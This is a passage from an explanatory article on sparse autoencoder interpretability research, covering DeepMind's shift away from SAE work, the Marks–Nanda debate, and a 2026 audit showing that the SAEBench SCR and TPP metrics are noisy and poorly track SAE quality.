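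SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in the data. An early SAE probe relied on a latent for question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probes. They acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. They also think they could have found the flaws without SAEs, because Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had got similar results by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

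It is less clear why the SAE probes failed. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. By the end, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat an ordinary probe on this task.

### What DeepMind gave up, and why

The team decided, at least in the short term, to deprioritise work on understanding and improving SAEs, which it called fundamental SAE research. It turned to other subjects, including how further training changes a model internally and how models reason before they answer. Smith and colleagues said that SAEs were not useless, that the team would keep using them, and that others should still study their flaws. They named Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign. But they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

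They found their own study disheartening but not enough to justify the decision by itself. They also cited three negative results from other researchers:

- Kantamneni and Engels tested SAE probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts in distribution, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods.
- Eoin Farrell and colleagues got poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model.
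- Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that simple methods were better than SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

Researchers have since disputed some of this evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu's benchmark underestimated SAEs and report that SAEs can outperform the simple methods. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has argued that tests with clean labels and little change in distribution may also underestimate them. In its work on detecting personal information, SAE probes generalized better than other methods from synthetic training data to real data. This is a commercial developer's own result, and Goodfire's criticism applies only partly to DeepMind's study, which did test a change in distribution.

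SCR and TPP played no visible part in the decision. Nanda co-authored the November paper as well as SAEBench and the DeepMind post, and two of his DeepMind colleagues worked on both SAEBench and the post, so the team knew the tests well. But Smith and colleagues don't mention either test or the November paper in the post. They refer to SAEBench once, as an example of how Farrell's experiment became a standard evaluation.

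Smith and colleagues do cite a "Karvonen et al." as one of the few successes, but for work on regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text. This appears to be a case study from Tilde Research, in which SAE latents helped stop a model from writing regular expressions in code where they weren't wanted. Marks had said that, if the account was true, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. Smith and colleagues considered the setting too niche to change their view.

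SAEBench had some influence on the wider debate. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels cite it to support their view that better reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful in practice. They were criticizing how researchers were improving SAEs, and they relied on SAEBench as a whole more than on either erasure test.

### Marks's objection and Nanda's answer

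Marks disagreed with the team about what its experiment had tested. Nanda had described the early hopes for SAEs: that they would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and break a model's activity down completely. Marks replied that sparse probes do not test the last two, because even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

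He thought a fairer test would let a person choose which latents a probe may use, as in SHIFT. A person who understands the task can reject a latent for question marks that a procedure limiting only the number of latents may keep. SCR is closer to this test than DeepMind's study was, because it removes latents that belong to a known unwanted concept. But it could not have settled the disagreement, because it compares SAEs only with one another.

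Nanda answered that the probing study was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come a close second, but he thought a large gap suggested either that harmful intent is not a real concept inside the model or that the SAEs had failed to find it.

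Marks's point is a good reason not to use the probing study to judge whether SAEs separate concepts cleanly. It is a weaker objection to DeepMind's decision, which was about how a team should spend its time. Repeated disappointing results on useful tasks are relevant to that decision whether the fault lies with SAEs or with the idea behind the tasks. Marks said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings probably needed to revise their views substantially. He had never relied on that hope, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

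### The team's position since

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had been disappointed by progress in reverse-engineering models, including its own, and would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. It recommended that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complex ones only when those fail. Nanda presented the same approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the statement came out.

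The team continued to make SAEs, and on 19 December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The collection includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what part of a model computes instead of copying its activations. A public Google DeepMind demonstration uses the collection to examine features relevant to safety.

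## The May 2026 audit of the two tests

SAEBench made SCR and TPP easy to run on any new SAE, but it did not establish whether a higher score means a better SAE. In May 2026 Chanin, who had co-written SAEBench and worked on its absorption metric, published an audit to test this. The audit covers five of the suite's eight original metrics and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that SAEBench added later. Chanin concluded that SCR and TPP "should not be used to evaluate SAEs".

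Researchers tend to improve SAEs through small changes, keeping whichever variant scores best. If the score is unreliable, they may keep changes that do nothing and discard ones that help. A good metric should therefore give nearly the same score when run twice on the same SAE, and scores should differ more between SAEs than between runs. The score should rise as an SAE trains, because an untrained SAE has learned nothing. Where researchers know how good each SAE is, the better ones should score higher. Chanin also wanted rankings to stay the same when a researcher changes a setting that shouldn't matter, such as the number of latents to ablate.

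### Repeatability

Chanin ran each metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise. The relative spread in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
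| SCR, top-20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.031 |
| TPP, top-20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.063 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |

The last column is for a researcher who runs the test once on each of two SAEs and wants 95% confidence that their scores really differ. Both scores are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate the noise, so he used the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a cut-off of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

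$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP at top-50, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083. If two SAEs score 0.09 and 0.15 in single runs, the gap of 0.06 is too small to tell which is better. At top-20, which SAEBench used for its main results, the smallest reliable difference is larger than this SAE's entire TPP score.

SCR is much less noisy. SAEBench reported that Matryoshka SAEs beat other types by 30–40% on metrics such as SCR. On a score of about 0.26, that would be a difference of at least 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.031. TPP was also steadier on some other models. Its relative spread at top-50 was 7.3% on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 5.7% on one for Llama 3.1 8B.

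Chanin also compared his average scores on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE with those SAEBench had published. They differed by at most 0.012, except for SCR at top-500, where his was 0.042 lower. An error in how he ran the tests is therefore unlikely to explain his results.

### Scores during training

To see whether scores rise with training, Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents per input across a batch instead of the number on each input. He tested 28 checkpoints of each SAE and fitted a straight line to the scores from checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens.

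Both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs at top-50 and top-500. TPP rose for all four at top-10 and barely changed at top-20. SCR at top-10 fell only for the two BatchTopK SAEs. The steeper of those two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the rest of training. That is a large loss, given that the two Gemma Scope SAEs scored 0.17 and 0.29 on this test.

In his introduction, Chanin says TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains. This is true only at larger *N*, not at top-10, the setting he calls canonical.

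In November 2024, Karvonen and colleagues had found that both scores rose during training on average. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | November 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| SAE types | Standard and TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Training | 200 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Part of training measured | From the untrained SAE onwards | After the first 100 million tokens |
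| Latents ablated | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Language-model judge | Yes | No |

Neither study varied these one at a time, so we don't know which of them explains the conflict. Both results could be correct, since most of the 2024 rise in SCR came in the first 20 million tokens, which Chanin's fitted lines leave out. But he also saw the decline at large *N* in a second set of SAEs he trained for only 300 million tokens.

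A falling score indicates a fault in a test only if the SAE is getting better at what the test measures. The BatchTopK SAEs may have become worse at separating concepts as they trained, because training can reward feature absorption, which makes a general concept harder to remove. Consistent with this explanation, SCR at top-10 did not fall for the Matryoshka SAEs, whose design resists absorption. Chanin did not measure absorption, so his results can't rule this explanation out. It is less convincing at top-50 and above, where SCR fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too.

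### Telling SAEs apart

Chanin also compared the differences between these four SAEs' average scores with the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. For SCR, the differences were 3.5 to 3.9 times as large as the fluctuations when *N* was 20 or less. For TPP at top-10, they were less than twice as large. SCR can therefore distinguish SAEs of very different designs, at least at small *N*.

Researchers more often need to compare similar SAEs. To test such comparisons, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant three times, with different random seeds. At top-10, the choice of variant accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in SCR and TPP scores, and on both tests a different variant won with each seed. On either test, winners picked at random would all differ about 38% of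 the time.

SCR at top-20 was more informative. The random seed accounted for 68% of the variation, the variant for 15% and changes between checkpoints for the remaining 17%. SCR therefore measured fairly stable differences between training runs, but most of them came from the seed, so a researcher who trained each design only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better design.

It is unclear how much this counts against the tests. The four variants ranked in the same order by reconstruction error for every seed, so they did differ in that respect. But nobody knows whether they differ in how well they separate concepts. If they don't, a good test of concept separation should not produce a consistent winner.

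### SAEs of known quality

To test SAEs against a known list of features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from features that they had chosen themselves. Their standard model has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. It produces an activation by adding up the features that are present:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b$$

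Here *d* is a feature's direction, *c* is its strength (zero for most features) and *b* is a constant. About 34 features are present at a time, and some are much more common than others. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be present only if its parent is present, to imitate the way "golden retriever" is a kind of "dog".

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so it could represent at most a quarter of the features individually. He measured their true quality mainly by pairing each latent with a different feature and averaging how closely their directions matched:

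$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here *w* is the latent's direction. Both vectors have length 1, so a perfect match scores 1. A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent is active when its feature is present and inactive when it isn't. Chanin counted a test as successful if it tracked either measure.

He then built artificial versions of SCR and TPP. For SCR, he trained a probe on data in which two unrelated features always appeared together, then ablated the latents for one of them. For TPP, he replaced the four professions with groups of four features that shared a parent. The table shows how well each test's ranking of the 35 SAEs matched the true ranking, where +1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship.

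| Test and measure of quality | Top-10 | Top-100 | Top-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR against MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR against F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP against MCC | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP against F1 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |

SCR tracked SAE quality reasonably well at top-10, but at top-500 it tended to give better SAEs lower scores. TPP at top-10 had almost no relationship with MCC and tended to give higher scores to SAEs with worse F1. TPP tracked MCC better at large *N*, but at those settings its score fell during training on Gemma.

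Chanin also built a perfect SAE by giving it the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. It scored lower on SCR at top-10 than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is harder to explain away than the falling scores during training, because the perfect SAE is known to be better than the trained ones.

The results also depended on the artificial model. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of it, one with rarer features, one with more common features and one with features that varied more in strength. TPP's correlation with MCC at top-10 was between +0.65 and +0.77 on these, much better than on the standard model. But each variant had only nine SAEs, and four of them were easy to rank because one was perfect and Chanin had deliberately broken the other three. Among the five ordinary SAEs, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too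 wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But with five SAEs, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the evidence is weak.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's model assumes that concepts are linear directions, which may not hold in real language models. They defend this as a minimum standard for SAEs because an SAE design that fails under the conditions it was made for is unlikely to succeed on a real model. The argument is less persuasive for tests of SAEs. Chanin's artificial SCR removes a concept made of one or two features, while a real concept such as gender probably involves more. Ablating ten latents may therefore be excessive on the artificial data but reasonable on a real model.

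### Possible causes

Chanin does not explain why the tests fail at large *N*, though he makes one suggestion about TPP. It tracked quality better when he tested it on features too rare for the SAEs to represent individually, and he suspects that it measures some kind of mixing between these features and the ones an SAE does represent. He notes that this pattern varied a lot across the other artificial models.

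A possible explanation for the SCR results is that a good SAE uses few latents for each concept. If a perfect SAE represents a concept with one latent, ablating the top ten also removes nine others, and ablating the top 500 removes about an eighth of its dictionary. Some of those latents may carry the information the probe uses once the spurious cue is gone. An SAE that spreads the concept over many latents would lose less. This conjecture would account for both the perfect SAE's poor score and SCR's reversal at large *N*. It doesn't explain TPP, which tracked MCC better as *N* grew.

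The results also depend on how the probe is trained, as Karvonen and colleagues had found in 2024. On the artificial data, training the probe with a batch size of 64 instead of SAEBench's default of 16 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from +0.79 to +0.54.

### The recommendation and the alternatives

Chanin advises researchers to avoid both tests. His case is stronger against TPP, which was too noisy at small *N* and fell during training at large *N*. Much of his evidence against SCR comes from values of *N* well above the 20 that Karvonen and colleagues used for SAEBench's main results. At *N* = 20, SCR still correlated positively with quality on the artificial data, but it fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. It is unclear how general that decline is, because Chanin did all the training comparisons on one layer of one language model and trained each of the four main SAEs only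 once.

Apart from reconstruction, sae-probes was the most reliable metric in the audit. Its scores rose steadily during training, and the differences between the four main SAEs were more than five times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. Chanin attributes this reliability to two design choices. First, sae-probes uses 113 datasets, while SAEBench's original sparse probing uses five and SCR and TPP use two each. Second, it chooses how strongly to regularise each probe by cross-validation, which tests several strengths on held-out data, so the result depends less on any one training setting.

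But sae-probes can't replace SCR and TPP, because it doesn't use the decoder. Chanin shuffled a Gemma Scope SAE's decoder so that each latent had the wrong direction. The SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, although ablating a latent would now remove the wrong direction. Its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero, and its TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004, although the TPP score for the intact SAE was very noisy. An SAE with random weights and normal sparsity also scored near zero on both tests. A random SAE had scored well in 2024, but it was far denser, which supports the explanation Karvonen and colleagues gave at the time.

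RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, also detected the shuffled decoder. Its main score was as repeatable as the sae-probes score and rose during training. RAVEL may be the best substitute in SAEBench for someone interested in interventions, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) raises doubts about these alternatives as well. It compared ordinary SAEs with baseline SAEs that kept some weights at or near their random starting values. It did not test SCR or TPP. In the main comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the best of these baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while the ordinary SAE scored 0.72 on both. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that good scores on such metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful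 features.

The ordinary SAEs still did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on each of these two metrics. The baseline that matched them on RAVEL was only partly random. Its latents' directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which still allowed a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was initially unrelated to. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the RAVEL score fell to about 0.56. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training baselines like these alongside any new SAE design and comparing the scores on each metric. The same comparison would be a useful check on SCR and TPP.
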